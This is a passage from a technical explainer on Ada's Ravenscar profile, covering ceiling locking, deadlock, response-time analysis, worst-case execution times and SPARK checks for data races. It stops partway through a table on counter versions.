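As a result, the run-time system needs no separate lock for a protected object. Burns and colleagues note that the ceiling priority alone provides mutual exclusion on one processor, and that tasks do not queue to enter the object, so engineers need not calculate how long a task might queue.

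The queue order keeps `Brake` out of the journal until `Logger` has left it. Suppose a watchdog task at priority 30 preempts `Logger` inside the journal, and `Brake` becomes ready in the meantime. When the watchdog finishes, `Logger` and `Brake` both have an active priority of 25. `Logger` is at the head of the queue, so it leaves the journal before `Brake` runs. If the scheduler put preempted tasks at the tail, `Brake` could call the journal while `Logger` was halfway through changing it.

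The argument also depends on its other premises. If `Logger` could execute a `delay until` inside the journal, it would give up the processor, and `Brake` could call the journal while `Logger` was still inside. If the journal's ceiling were 10, `Brake` could interrupt `Logger` and call the journal. The priority check would protect the data, but `Brake` would get an exception when the train needed to stop, so it is better to find wrong ceilings before the program runs. On several processors, step 3 fails because another task can run at the same time as *L*.

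### Two objects in opposite order

The classic deadlock over shared data involves two tasks that take the same two locks in opposite order. Suppose the train also has a table of faults. `Logger` calls the fault table while inside the journal, and `Brake` calls the journal while inside the fault table.

The two objects must have the same ceiling, which here is 25. `Logger` calls the fault table while running at the journal's ceiling, so the table's ceiling must be at least as high as the journal's. `Brake` calls the journal while running at the table's ceiling, so the journal's ceiling must also be at least as high as the table's.

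| Step | Ordinary locks | Ceiling locking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Logger` locks the journal | `Logger` enters the journal at priority 25 |
| 2 | `Brake` preempts `Logger` and locks the fault table | `Brake` becomes ready but cannot preempt `Logger` |
| 3 | `Brake` asks for the journal and waits for `Logger` | `Logger` enters the fault table, then leaves both objects |
| 4 | `Logger` asks for the fault table and waits for `Brake` | `Brake` runs and uses both objects |

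With ordinary locks, both tasks now wait forever. Under ceiling locking, `Brake` cannot run between `Logger`'s two calls.

The same argument applies to any number of tasks and objects. Tasks can deadlock over access to protected objects only if each task in a circle waits for an object that the next task occupies. No task ever finds an object occupied, so the circle cannot form, and programmers do not have to agree on an order in which to use the objects. The Ada Rapporteur Group excludes one case, in which a protected operation calls another operation on the same object. For example, if a journal operation called a fault table operation that then called the journal again, the task would be waiting for itself.

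### How long a lower-priority task can block

Ceiling locking also ensures that lower-priority tasks can block a task at most once per activation. Let *T* be a task with priority *p* that has just become ready. A lower-priority task can run ahead of *T* only if it is already inside an object whose ceiling is at least *p*. It cannot enter such an object later, because it would first have to run at its own priority while *T* was ready.

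Two tasks with lower priority than *T* cannot both be inside such objects. Once one is inside, it runs at priority *p* or above, so the other could enter an object only by preempting it. That would require a priority above *p*, which no task with lower priority than *T* has.

So at most one task can block *T*. When that task leaves its outermost object, its priority falls below *p*, and *T* runs before it. Once *T* has started, no lower-priority task can run until *T* next waits.

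If *T* waits partway through its work, another task can enter an object in the meantime and block *T* again when *T* wakes. Sha and colleagues prove that a task that suspends itself *n* times during an activation can be blocked at most *n* + 1 times. For example, a task could be blocked twice if it starts a sensor, waits a millisecond using `delay until`, and then reads the sensor. This is another reason Ravenscar's task templates normally have a single wait per loop.

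The blocking time of *T* is therefore the length of the longest single operation that can block it:

*B*(*T*) = the largest *C*(*L*, *P*) for which priority(*L*) < priority(*T*) ≤ ceiling(*P*).

Here *C*(*L*, *P*) is the longest time that task *L* needs inside object *P*, including any nested calls and the epilogue. If no operation qualifies, *B*(*T*) is zero.

The next table includes the `Speed` object (ceiling 20) and an object for the driver's settings (ceiling 5), but leaves out the fault table. The times are invented.

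| Task | Priority | Longest time in each object (ms) | Blocking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Brake` | 25 | Journal 0.1 | 2 |
| `Reader` | 20 | Speed 0.1 | 2 |
| `Display` | 5 | Speed 0.3, settings 1 | 4 |
| `Logger` | 2 | Journal 2, settings 4 | 0 |

Either `Logger` in the journal or `Display` in `Speed` could block `Reader`, but only one of them can do so in any activation. The blocking time for `Reader` is therefore the longer of the two delays, 2 ms, rather than their sum. The deadline calculation uses this figure together with the execution times.

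An implementation can increase these figures by rounding ceilings up, which the standard allows. The annotated text, *D.3. Priority Ceiling Locking*, gives the example of a system that raises every ordinary ceiling to the highest ordinary priority. The proof still holds for such a system, but `Logger`'s 4 ms in the settings object could also block `Brake` and `Reader`, doubling their blocking times. The run-time system's own work for lower-priority tasks can also delay a task, so *D.2. Priority Scheduling* requires vendors to document the longest such delay.

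### Origins of the protocol

Sha and colleagues credit Lampson and Redell with the first discussion of priority inversion, in 1980. Lampson and Redell were working with monitors, an earlier construct much like protected objects. They suggested running each monitor at a higher priority than any task that would ever call it, which is very similar to Ada's rule.

Sha and colleagues analysed two other protocols. In basic priority inheritance, a task that holds a lock keeps its own priority until a more urgent task waits for the lock, and then takes on that task's priority. This would also cut `Brake`'s wait for the journal to 2 ms. However, it does not prevent deadlock, and a task that needs several locks may have to wait for a different lower-priority task to release each one. With *n* lower-priority tasks and *m* locks that could block it, the task may have to wait for as many as min(*n*, *m*)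 operations.

The priority ceiling protocol of Sha and colleagues adds the condition that a task may take a lock only if its priority is higher than the ceilings of all locks that other tasks hold. A task may therefore have to wait for a free lock, but Sha and colleagues proved that deadlock cannot occur and that a task waits for at most one lower-priority operation. A task can start running and only later have to wait.

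Baker (1991), in *Stack-Based Scheduling of Realtime Processes*, moved the ceiling test to the point where a task starts. A task may not start until its priority is higher than the ceilings of all resources in use, and once started it never has to wait for a resource. Baker's policy also covers priorities that change with deadlines. For fixed priorities, Ada's rule has the same effect, because a task inside a protected object runs at the object's ceiling priority, which keeps tasks at or below that priority from starting.

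Baker showed that early blocking needs at most two switches between tasks per activation, while the original protocol may need four. Early blocking can delay a task that uses no shared data in situations where the original protocol would not. For tasks that do use shared data, the longest possible delay is no worse.

Baker originally wanted to save memory. If tasks never stop partway through their work, they can share one stack. In one of his examples, a hundred jobs at ten priority levels need 100 kilobytes of stack instead of 1,000. Ordinary Ada tasks keep their stacks while they wait, so they do not get this saving automatically, but they can still use the locking policy.

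### Deadlocks that remain

The proof covers tasks that try to enter a protected object, but tasks also wait for signals from one another. In the following program, one task drives the train between stations and another operates the doors. The procedures that do this are in a package defined elsewhere.

```ada
pragma Profile (Ravenscar);

package Station is
   task Doors with Priority => 10;
   task Drive with Priority => 12;
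end Station;

with Ada.Synchronous_Task_Control;
use  Ada.Synchronous_Task_Control;
with Equipment;                   --  defined elsewhere

package body Station is
   Train_Stopped : Suspension_Object;
   Doors_Closed  : Suspension_Object;

   task body Doors is
   begin
      loop
         Suspend_Until_True (Train_Stopped);
         Equipment.Open_And_Close_Doors;
         Set_True (Doors_Closed);
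      end loop;
   end Doors;

   task body Drive is
   begin
      loop
         Suspend_Until_True (Doors_Closed);
         Equipment.Go_To_Next_Station;
         Set_True (Train_Stopped);
      end loop;
   end Drive;
end Station;
```

The Ada Reference Manual specifies that suspension objects start out false, so `Doors` and `Drive` wait for each other forever. The program obeys every Ravenscar restriction. Only one task waits on each object, and neither task is inside a protected operation, so the run-time system does not raise an exception.

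This seems to contradict the official guidance. Burns and colleagues write that the profile "assures absence of deadlocks" by requiring ceiling locking, and ISO/IEC write that it "ensures the absence of deadlocks". But both guides describe deadlock there as the result of circular ownership of shared resources. ISO/IEC distinguish a blocked task, which is waiting for a resource that a lower-priority task holds, from a suspended one, which is waiting for a time or an event. In those terms, `Doors` and `Drive` are suspended. But Burns and colleagues define deadlock more broadly in their section on formal analysis, as a state in which every process waits at a synchronisation primitive and none is left to release the others. If these two tasks were the whole system, they would be deadlocked by that definition.

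Even the narrower claim fails if a program hands out resources through entries. The `Resource` type from the first section, with its `Seize` entry and `Release` procedure, is legal under Ravenscar. Suppose two library-level objects of this type control the radio and a voice recorder:

1. A low-priority task seizes the radio. It leaves the protected object as soon as `Seize` finishes, so it returns to its own priority while still holding the radio.
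2. A high-priority task preempts it, seizes the recorder, and then waits for the radio.
3. The low-priority task resumes and waits for the recorder.

Each entry has only one caller waiting, so the program breaks no restriction, but neither task can continue. The ceiling protects the variable `Free` but not the radio. For the same reason, priority inversion can return whenever a task holds a resource after leaving the protected object.

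The Ada Rapporteur Group more carefully rules out only deadlock "involving only protected subprograms", and only on a single processor. Protected subprograms are procedures and functions, not entries. The Ada Reference Manual's *D.3 Priority Ceiling Locking* (2000), which describes Ada 95, already had the same note.

The deadline calculation does not find these faults, because it assumes that tasks are released as planned and checks only whether the processor can keep up. A standard remedy for seized resources is to make every task take them in the same fixed order. For signals, an engineer can draw an arrow from each task to every task it wakes. If the arrows form no loops, and every chain starts with a clock or an interrupt, the tasks cannot wait for one another in a circle. A loop needs closer study but is not always a fault. The station program works if `Doors` calls `Set_True (Doors_Closed)`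 once before its loop, assuming the doors start closed.

Burns and colleagues recommend model checking for such questions. The engineer describes the program as a set of states and the possible steps between them, and a tool searches every state the program can reach. For the station program, a state consists of each task's position in its loop and the values of the two flags. In the original version, once both tasks reach their first wait, neither can take another step, and the tool reports the steps that led there. In the corrected version, at least one task can always continue, provided the equipment procedures finish.

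In model checking, the number of states can grow too large to search, and a check with six tasks does not prove the result for seven. The second limitation matters less under Ravenscar, because the set of tasks is fixed. A theorem prover can establish a result for any number of tasks, but it takes more skill to use. With either method, the engineer must also make sure the model matches the program. Burns and colleagues say that this link cannot be formal, because Ada has no formal mathematical semantics, but that standard task patterns make it easier to establish.

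## How response-time analysis shows whether deadlines are met

A task can be blocked, and higher-priority tasks can interrupt it, perhaps several times. For each task, response-time analysis adds these delays to the time its own code takes to run and compares the total with the task's deadline.

### Describing a task in numbers

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | Period | The time between releases of a periodic task, or the minimum gap between releases of a sporadic one |
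| *D* | Deadline | The longest time the task may take to finish, counted from its release |
| *C* | Worst-case execution time | An upper bound on the processor time for one activation |
| *B* | Blocking time | The longest time a lower-priority task can hold it up, which ceiling locking limits to one operation |
| *R* | Response time | The longest time from release to completion, which the analysis calculates |

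Burns and colleagues give the example of a task with *T* = 30 ms, *D* = 20 ms and *C* = 2.73 ms. An event releases it at most once every 30 ms, and it must then get up to 2.73 ms of processor time within 20 ms.

The simple form of the analysis requires each task's deadline to be no longer than its period. Otherwise a task could still be unfinished with one activation when the next began, and the calculation would have to cover both.

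### Assigning priorities

The programmer chooses each task's priority, which Ravenscar then keeps fixed. The usual rule, called deadline-monotonic, gives tasks with shorter deadlines higher priorities. When every task's deadline equals its period, engineers call the rule rate-monotonic.

If any fixed assignment of priorities meets all the deadlines, the deadline-monotonic one does too. Burns and Wellings (2001) show this in their lecture slides by swapping neighbours. Suppose an assignment works, but task *i* is just above task *j* even though *j* has the shorter deadline. If the programmer swaps them, *j* can only finish sooner. Task *i* now has to wait for *j*, but it still finishes in time:

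1. Before the swap, *j* finished within its own deadline, which is shorter than *i*'s deadline and therefore shorter than *i*'s period.
2. In that time the processor completed one activation of *i*, one of *j* and all the higher-priority work.
3. After the swap the processor has the same work to do, so *i* finishes no later than *j* used to.

The swap does not affect any other task. Repeating it turns every working assignment into the deadline-monotonic one.

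The rule ignores how important a task is. In the train program, `Brake` has a deadline of half a second and `Reader` has a period of 10 ms, so the rule would give `Reader` the higher priority. The program gives it to `Brake` instead. Burns and colleagues explain that a designer might do this to protect a critical task from other tasks' faults, because when a task runs for longer than its assumed maximum, the tasks with lower priorities are the most likely to miss their deadlines. However, some sets of tasks that could meet all their deadlines under the rule can't do so under a different order. Response-time analysis works for any order of priorities, so the engineer can check whether the chosen one meets every deadline.

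### The utilisation test

The quickest test adds up the fraction of the processor that each task needs. For *n* tasks, the condition is

*C*₁/*T*₁ + *C*₂/*T*₂ + … + *C*ₙ/*T*ₙ ≤ *n*(2^(1/*n*) − 1).

The left side is the utilisation. The right side is 1 for a single task, 0.83 for two and 0.78 for three, and approaches 0.69 as the number of tasks grows. The test assumes that the tasks share no data, their deadlines equal their periods and their priorities are rate-monotonic.

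If tasks share data, the engineer has to examine them one at a time. With the tasks numbered from the highest priority down, task *i* passes if

*C*₁/*T*₁ + … + *C*ᵢ/*T*ᵢ + *B*ᵢ/*T*ᵢ ≤ *i*(2^(1/*i*) − 1).

The test is sufficient but not necessary. Tasks that pass will always meet their deadlines, but tasks that fail may also meet them unless the utilisation is above 1. Burns and colleagues mistakenly call the test "necessary but not sufficient", though the sentences that follow describe it correctly.

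Two sets of three tasks from Burns and Wellings show that a task set can fail the utilisation test and still meet its deadlines. The first has periods of 30, 40 and 50 and a utilisation of 0.82. The second has periods of 20, 40 and 80 and a utilisation of exactly 1, so it uses the processor completely. Both exceed the test's limit of 0.78, but only the first misses a deadline. In the second, each period divides the longer ones evenly, so the releases line up well. The test does not account for this because it uses only the total utilisation.

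### The response-time recurrence

Joseph and Pandya published a response-time analysis in 1986. *Applying New Scheduling Theory to Static Priority Pre-emptive Scheduling* (Audsley, Burns and colleagues, 1993) gave it a form that is easier to extend.

Suppose task *i* finishes *R*ᵢ after it becomes ready. During that time, the processor runs task *i*, completes any lower-priority operation that blocks it, and runs every higher-priority task that becomes ready. The higher-priority tasks take the most time when they all become ready at the same moment as task *i* and then become ready again as often as their periods allow. A task with period *T*ⱼ then becomes ready ⌈*R*ᵢ/*T*ⱼ⌉ times before task *i* finishes, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For example, a task with period 7 becomes ready ⌈11/7⌉ = 2 times in a window of 11 units, at times 0 and 7.

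Adding the three amounts gives

*R*ᵢ = *C*ᵢ + *B*ᵢ + Σ ⌈*R*ᵢ/*T*ⱼ⌉ *C*ⱼ,

where the sum covers every task *j* with a higher priority than task *i*.

*R*ᵢ is on both sides of the equation, so the engineer finds it by repeated substitution, starting with *C*ᵢ. Putting each value into the right side gives the next one. The value never falls from one step to the next, so the engineer can stop once it exceeds the deadline, which means the task fails the test. Otherwise, the engineer continues until the value stops changing, and that value is the response time.

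For tasks that share no data and can all become ready together, this test is both sufficient and necessary. Burns and Wellings note that a task that fails it will miss a deadline at some point unless the execution times were too pessimistic. Blocking makes the test somewhat conservative, because the longest blocking operation may never coincide with the busiest moment.

### A worked example

This set of tasks also comes from Burns and Wellings, with names added. Each deadline equals the period, and the tasks share no data.

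| Task | Period and deadline | Execution time | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Fast` | 7 | 3 | 0.43 |
| `Middle` | 12 | 3 | 0.25 |
| `Slow` | 20 | 5 | 0.25 |

The total utilisation is 0.93, well above 0.78, so the quick test fails.

`Fast` has the highest priority and nothing can delay it, so its response time is 3. For `Middle`, the first trial value is 3. `Fast` becomes ready once in that time, which gives 3 + 3 = 6. `Fast` still becomes ready only once in 6 units, so the response time of `Middle` is 6.

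`Slow` takes more steps:

| Trial value | Releases of `Fast` | Releases of `Middle` | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 5 + 6 + 3 = 14 |
| 14 | 2 | 2 | 5 + 6 + 6 = 17 |
| 17 | 3 | 2 | 5 + 9 + 6 = 20 |
| 20 | 3 | 2 | 5 + 9 + 6 = 20 |

The response times are 3, 6 and 20, so all three tasks meet their deadlines, `Slow` with nothing to spare.

Tracing the schedule confirms the result. If all three tasks become ready at time 0, `Slow` first runs from 6 to 7, after the other two have finished. `Fast` runs again from 7 to 10, and `Slow` continues from 10 to 12. `Middle` then starts again, `Fast` interrupts it from 14 to 17, and `Middle` finishes at 18. `Slow` runs for its last two units from 18 to 20.

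### How one more unit causes a miss

Small changes to this set have very different effects:

| Change | `Fast` | `Middle` | `Slow` |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | 20 |
| `Slow` spends 1 of its 5 units in data it shares with `Middle` | 3 | 7 | 20 |
| `Slow` needs 6 units instead of 5 | 3 | 6 | 21, too late |
| A new top-priority task needs 1 unit every 40 | 4 | 7 | 21, too late |
| A new top-priority task needs 1 unit every 20 | 4 | 7 | 28, too late |

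In the second row, the ceiling of the shared data is the priority of `Middle`, so `Slow` can block `Middle` for 1 unit but cannot block `Fast`. If `Slow` held the data for 2 units, the response time of `Middle` would increase from 7 to 11, because `Middle` would still be running when `Fast` returned at time 7.

The same effect explains the last row. The new task takes 5% of the processor and total utilisation stays below 1, but the task delays the completion of `Slow` past time 20, when the new task is released again, and then past 21 and 24, when `Fast` and `Middle` are released again. An engineer applying the test would stop as soon as the trial value reached 21, but continuing the calculation gives 28.

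Ravenscar forbids programs to create tasks while they run because each new task would change the response-time sum for every lower-priority task, so a calculation made before the program starts would no longer be valid. In principle, a program could repeat the calculation before creating a task and refuse if a deadline would be missed, but then nobody could guarantee in advance that the new task's work would be done. That guarantee is essential if the work is, for example, raising an emergency alarm.

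### Conditions the profile does not enforce

The recurrence uses a single period for each task, so each task must have one kind of release event, with a known minimum time between events. A program can obey all of Ravenscar's restrictions without meeting either condition.

An example from Audsley and colleagues shows the effect of a second wait. A clock starts a high-priority task every 12 units, but the task then waits up to 4 units for a message before doing 3 units of work. A low-priority task needs 6 units and has a deadline of 10. If the engineer leaves the wait for the message out of the analysis, the recurrence gives the low-priority task a response time of 9.

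Suppose the message arrives at time 4, just as the low-priority task becomes ready. The high-priority task runs from 4 to 7. At time 12 the clock starts it again, and this time the message is already there, so it runs from 12 to 15. Although its period is 12, it has run twice within 11 units. The low-priority task runs from 7 to 12 and from 15 to 16, so it finishes 12 units after its release and misses its deadline.

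The variation in when a task becomes ready is called release jitter. If *J*ⱼ is the longest such delay for task *j*, the analysis can account for it by replacing ⌈*R*ᵢ/*T*ⱼ⌉ with ⌈(*R*ᵢ + *J*ⱼ)/*T*ⱼ⌉. In this example, ⌈(9 + 4)/12⌉ = 2, which gives the correct response time of 12. The engineer still needs a limit on how late the message can be, and that limit may depend on other tasks or another computer.

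The minimum gap matters for a similar reason. In the worked example the processor is busy for the whole of the first 20 units, so a single extra release of `Middle` in that time would make `Slow` late. The programmer can enforce a gap with `delay until`, as in the door alarm task. Vardanega (2019), in *Programming real-time systems (in Ada)*, points out a flaw in code that reads the clock after the task wakes up. A higher-priority task may run first, so the clock reading is late and the enforced gap is longer than it needs to be. He has the protected entry record the time instead. Applied to the door alarm, the entry and the task's loop become:

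```ada
entry Wait (Released : out Time) when Signalled is
begin
   Released  := Clock;
   Signalled := False;
end Wait;

--  in the task body:
loop
   delay until Next;
   Door.Wait (Released);
   Handle_Door;
   Next := Released + Minimum_Gap;
end loop;
```

Some events come in bursts, and a single minimum gap overstates how often they occur. Audsley and colleagues mention a satellite in which interrupts can arrive 960 microseconds apart, but only four times before a gap of 10 ms. An analysis that used 960 microseconds as the period would count 11 interrupts in 10 ms instead of 4. Audsley and colleagues give a longer formula that uses both the gap within a burst and the gap between bursts.

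A program can also detect missed deadlines while it runs. Vardanega does this with timing events, which Ravenscar permits at library level. The task sets an event for its deadline and cancels it on finishing, so the handler runs only if the task is late. This catches misses from any cause, including an underestimated execution time, but only once the deadline has passed. In *Preservation of Timing Properties with the Ada Ravenscar Profile* (2010), Vardanega concluded that the profile needs a minor extension to enforce and monitor timing properties fully. His later course material assumes a version of Ravenscar with restricted execution-time timers.

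### Where execution times come from

*C* is an input to the formulas, and it is usually the hardest one to find. An engineer can time the code as it runs, analyse it without running it, or combine the two methods.

Measurement is simple because engineers only have to run the task many times on the real processor and record the longest time. However, the slowest path may need an unusual combination of inputs that no test includes. Engineers often add a safety margin, but they cannot tell from the measurements alone how large it should be.

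Static analysis calculates a bound that covers every input. Hölscher, Heider and Chen (2026), in *LLTA*, describe how it works and present an open-source tool for two inexpensive microcontrollers. The tool divides the program into basic blocks, which are runs of instructions that the processor can enter only at the start and leave only at the end. The analysis then has three steps:

1. **Limit the loops.** Each loop needs a maximum number of iterations. The compiler can work this out for simple counting loops, and the programmer has to state it for the others. One loop without a limit makes the whole bound infinite.
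2. **Find the cost of each block.** This requires a model of how long the processor takes over each instruction, including the effects of its caches.
3. **Find the most expensive path.** If block *b* costs *c*(*b*) and runs *n*(*b*) times, the tool looks for the largest possible sum of *c*(*b*) × *n*(*b*). The counts must obey the loop limits, and the program must enter each block as often as it leaves it.

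The third step can include paths that the program never takes. Suppose a loop runs 20 times and alternates between a branch of 4 cycles and one of 10. The branches take 140 cycles in total, but unless someone specifies that they alternate, the tool will count the longer branch every time and report 200.

Even current research tools need some manual help. *Reducing End-to-End Latency of Cause-Effect Chains with Shared Cache Analysis* (2026) describes an analysis that takes its loop limits from an existing tool, and the researchers add facts by hand where the tool is insufficient.

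Hölscher and colleagues compared their bounds with measurements on real chips. These are four of the results for the ESP32-C6, a processor running at 160 MHz:

| Program | Longest measured time (cycles) | Calculated bound (cycles) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image transform (`jfdctint`) | 2,288 | 2,590 | 1.1 |
| Matrix multiplication (`matmult`) | 99,815 | 143,211 | 1.4 |
| Bubble sort (`bsort100`) | 83,272 | 256,785 | 3.1 |
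| Data compression (`compress`) | 4,811 | 195,207 | 41 |

The ratios overstate the error by an unknown amount, because each program ran with only one input and another input might take longer. Still, a designer who has to reserve 41 times the usual running time will find it hard to fit other tasks on the processor.

On both chips, every bound that the tool reported as sound was above the measured time. On the MSP430, it marked eight bounds as unsound because the programs called library routines it could not analyse. Measured times exceeded five of these bounds, at worst by a factor of nearly 1,800.

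The tool combines methods, since its execution times for instructions come partly from measurements of the chips. Hölscher and colleagues warn that an error in these times would affect every bound and that the tool cannot detect one.

### Caches and pipelines

On a simple processor, an instruction always takes the same time. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used code or data, so on a processor that has one, the time to fetch an instruction depends on what the program did earlier. On the ESP32-C6, an addition takes 1 cycle, but fetching code that is not in the cache takes 347. An analyser has to work out what the cache must contain at each point in the program, whichever path led there. If it cannot prove that an instruction is in the cache, it has to count 347 cycles.

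Interruptions can also lengthen a task's execution time, because the higher-priority task's code may push the interrupted task's code out of the cache. The ESP32-C6's cache has 1,024 lines of 32 bytes, and reloading all of them at 347 cycles each would take about 2.2 ms. Few tasks need the whole cache, but a worst-case execution time calculated for a task on its own does not include this reloading time, so the engineer has to add an allowance for each interruption.

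Turning the cache off would remove the uncertainty. ESA's *Schedulability analysis* (2007) rejects this for spacecraft because the processor becomes drastically slower.

Pipelines are another source of uncertainty. A pipelined processor starts one instruction before it has finished the previous one, so the time an instruction takes depends on the instructions around it. Many processors also predict which way a branch will go and lose time when the prediction is wrong. The ESP32-C6 predicts by a fixed rule, so the analyser can assign each branch a definite time. Faster processors base their predictions on past behaviour, which the analyser would also have to track. On some of them, a cache hit can even lead to a longer total time than a miss because it changes the order in which later instructions run. This means it is not always safe for the analysis to assume the slowest outcome at each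 step.

Hölscher and colleagues avoid these problems by supporting only simple chips. For complex processors, engineers can use commercial tools such as aiT, which needs a detailed model of the particular hardware (*FreeSBee*, 2026). Processors that share a cache or memory bus can also delay one another.

To reduce the processor time lost to cautious figures, Burns and Wellings suggest using worst-case figures to guarantee the hard tasks, but only average execution times and event rates to check that the complete set of tasks fits. Soft tasks may then finish late during a busy period. If this still wastes too much processor time, the remaining option is to reduce the worst-case times themselves, for example by simplifying the code.

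### The cost of the run-time system

The recurrence assumes that the processor switches between tasks in no time. In reality, the run-time system has to handle clock interrupts, put tasks in queues and save and restore their state. Vardanega, Zamorano and de la Puente (2005), in *On the Dynamic Semantics and the Timing Behavior of Ravenscar Kernels*, extend the formula to include this work. With simplified symbols, it becomes

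*R*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ + *E* + *C*ᵢ + Σ ⌈(*R*ᵢ + *J*ⱼ)/*T*ⱼ⌉ (*E* + *C*ⱼ + *X*) + *K* + *H*.

*E* is the time to make a task ready and switch to it. *X* is the time to suspend it and switch to another. While task *i* is unfinished, *K* is the total time spent on clock interrupts and *H* is the total time spent on other interrupt handlers. For a periodic task, the engineer also adds any inaccuracy in its wake-up time.

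The run-time system sometimes disables interrupts to protect its own data, which can block a task just as a protected object can. Vardanega and colleagues show that a Ravenscar task incurs only one of these delays per activation, so *B*ᵢ is the longer of the two, not their sum.

In the worked example, `Slow` finishes exactly at its deadline, so any overhead makes it late. By time 20, the processor has started six activations and switched away from five, a total of 11 switches. If the units are milliseconds and each switch takes 10 microseconds, `Slow` finishes at 20.11 ms, even without counting interrupts.

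Audsley and colleagues re-examined a real avionics design, an 18-task Ada system that manages an aircraft's weapons. An older rate-monotonic test had shown only that the eight highest-priority tasks would meet their deadlines. The recurrence showed that every task would do so except task 11, which could take up to 116 ms to finish but had a deadline of 100 ms. In earlier simulations, task 11 had occasionally missed its deadline.

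However, task 16 had also missed its 200 ms deadline once, although the recurrence gave it a response time of 145 ms. Audsley and colleagues suggested that the analysis had underestimated the run-time system's work. An increase of 3.2% would push task 16 past 150 ms, when four higher-priority tasks become ready again. Running them would delay task 16 until three more became ready, and the combined delay would make it miss its deadline. The 55 ms margin therefore depended on the unaccounted overhead staying below 5 ms.

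An engineer therefore needs accurate figures for the run-time system. The Ada standard requires vendors to document some of them, but Burns and colleagues note that these do not include the time taken to switch between tasks or to manage the queue of delayed tasks.

### Checking the analysis itself

The basic recurrence is short enough to check by hand, but extensions for more complicated systems are easy to get wrong. If an analysis is unsound, a system can pass it and still miss deadlines. *Extending Rely-Guarantee thinking to handle Real-Time Scheduling* (2023) quotes researchers who complained of "an alarming number of errata correcting or retracting unsound schedulability analyses".

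Those researchers created Prosa, a library of scheduling theory for the proof assistant Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) describes several tools that build on Prosa. One tool, POET, calculates response times and produces a certificate for each result, which Rocq can check independently. Other work connects Prosa's timing proofs to verified schedulers written in C, but so far only to those without interrupts.

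Prosa covers only a core part of scheduling theory, and extending it takes considerable expertise. *ProsaBuddy* and *PROVE-RT* (2026) use language models to write more of the proofs. Rocq rejects any proof with a faulty step, whether a person or a model wrote it, but people still have to make sure that the theorem describes the system they are building.

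## What the compiler, the running program and the SPARK tools each check

A response-time calculation is valid only if the program follows the rules that the calculation assumes. Tasks must not end, wait inside protected operations, or call objects whose ceilings are too low. The compiler can check some of Ravenscar's rules from the source text, but a program can break others only by making a particular call at run time. Ravenscar doesn't require any check for the serious mistake of sharing an unprotected variable between tasks.

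SPARK is a subset of Ada with tools, mainly GNATprove, that prove properties of a program from its source. They find most of these mistakes earlier.

| Mistake | With Ravenscar alone | With SPARK |
|---|---|---|
| Using a banned construct, such as `select` | Compiler rejects the program | Compiler rejects the program |
| Two tasks waiting on one entry or suspension object | `Program_Error` at the second call | Reported if two tasks could ever make the call |
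| Calling a protected object from above its ceiling | `Program_Error` at the call | Failed proof for that caller and object |
| Waiting inside a protected operation | `Program_Error` at the wait | Reported if the operation could reach a wait |
| Letting a task end | Whatever the vendor documents | Failed proof that the task never ends |
| Sharing an unprotected variable | Possibly no sign at all | Reported as a possible data race |
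| Starting tasks before initialisation is complete | Possibly no sign at all | Ruled out by a compulsory setting |

### Errors that appear only at run time

Testing finds some of the run-time errors much more easily than others. Priorities are fixed, so a task that calls a protected object with too low a ceiling normally fails every time it makes the call, and a test only has to reach that call. Two tasks that use the same entry may run for months without trouble, because the exception is raised only if one calls while the other is still waiting. The same applies to suspension objects. The *Ada.Synchronous_Task_Control* library code in GNAT, AdaCore's Ada compiler, builds a suspension object from a protected object whose single entry has a queue limit of one.

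GNAT detects waits inside protected operations by counting how many protected operations each task is currently inside, as Charlet (2004), in *[Ada] improve handling of pragma Detect_Blocking*, explained. If a task's count is above zero when it starts an operation that could wait, the run-time system raises `Program_Error`, even if the task would not have had to wait this time, for example because the barrier of the entry it called was open.

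Without `Detect_Blocking`, a wait inside a protected operation could cause deadlock or let two tasks into the protected object at once, according to the Ada Rapporteur Group's *Annotated Ada Reference Manual*. But Burns and colleagues point out that the check does not cover a task that waits outside the Ada environment, such as in an operating system call or in code written in another language. For example, if a protected operation calls a C driver that waits for a device, `Detect_Blocking` need not detect the wait.

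### Errors that Ravenscar need not detect

Suppose `Reader` stores the train's position in two ordinary variables, one for the line and one for the distance along it. `Display` reads the line, and then `Reader` interrupts it and updates both variables because the train has just joined another line. When `Display` resumes, it combines the old line with the new distance and shows a place where the train has never been.

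Ada classes this as erroneous execution, which means the language no longer guarantees anything about the program's behaviour, even though the program compiles and usually works. Ravenscar's designers meant all shared data to be in protected or atomic objects, but Burns and colleagues note that the profile does not require a compiler to detect shared data that isn't.

Similar errors can occur at start-up if a task runs before the program has initialised its data. The guide's example program handles this by making every task wait until 100 ms after a start time recorded during initialisation. Burns and colleagues write that this has the same effect as the `Sequential` setting, which holds all tasks back until initialisation is complete. For tasks, this is true only if initialisation finishes within the 100 ms. The delay does not protect against interrupt handlers running too early, because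 they cannot wait and may run as soon as the program attaches them.

### The rules SPARK adds

A SPARK program that uses tasks needs two lines of configuration:

```ada
pragma Profile (Ravenscar);      --  or Jorvik
pragma Partition_Elaboration_Policy (Sequential);
```

The second line prevents tasks and interrupt handlers from running too early. SPARK also requires every variable inside a protected object to have an initial value, so no task can read such a variable before it has been set.

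The main additional rule is that tasks may share only synchronised objects. AdaCore's *Tasks and Synchronization*, the current definition of SPARK's tasking rules, lists these as protected objects, suspension objects, atomic variables, constants, and variables that never change after initialisation. Any other variable must belong to a single task or a single protected object.

GNATprove enforces the rules through flow analysis and proof. Flow analysis works out which variables each piece of code may read or write and which operations it may call, directly or through other procedures. For a possible error, proof forms a logical statement that would rule it out, such as "this index is always within the array", and tries to show that the statement is true. Both methods are conservative, so GNATprove can report a problem in a program that would never fail.

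### Data races and other races

GNATprove looks for data races by comparing the variables that each task may use. AdaCore's *Concurrency and Ravenscar Profile* gives the example of a bank with four tasks of the same type. Each task waits for a new account and then adds one to an ordinary variable, `Num_Accounts`. GNATprove reports a "possible data race" and names the variable and the tasks that use it.

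These four tasks have equal priorities, so on one processor they could not interrupt one another during the addition. GNATprove still reports the race, which is sensible because someone might later change a priority or move a task to another processor.

Removing the data race does not necessarily make the program correct. AdaCore's chapter goes through several versions of the counter. This table adds invented figures, a limit of 100 accounts, and the assumption that the tasks now have different priorities.

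| Version | Data race? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variable | Yes | The language guarantees nothing |
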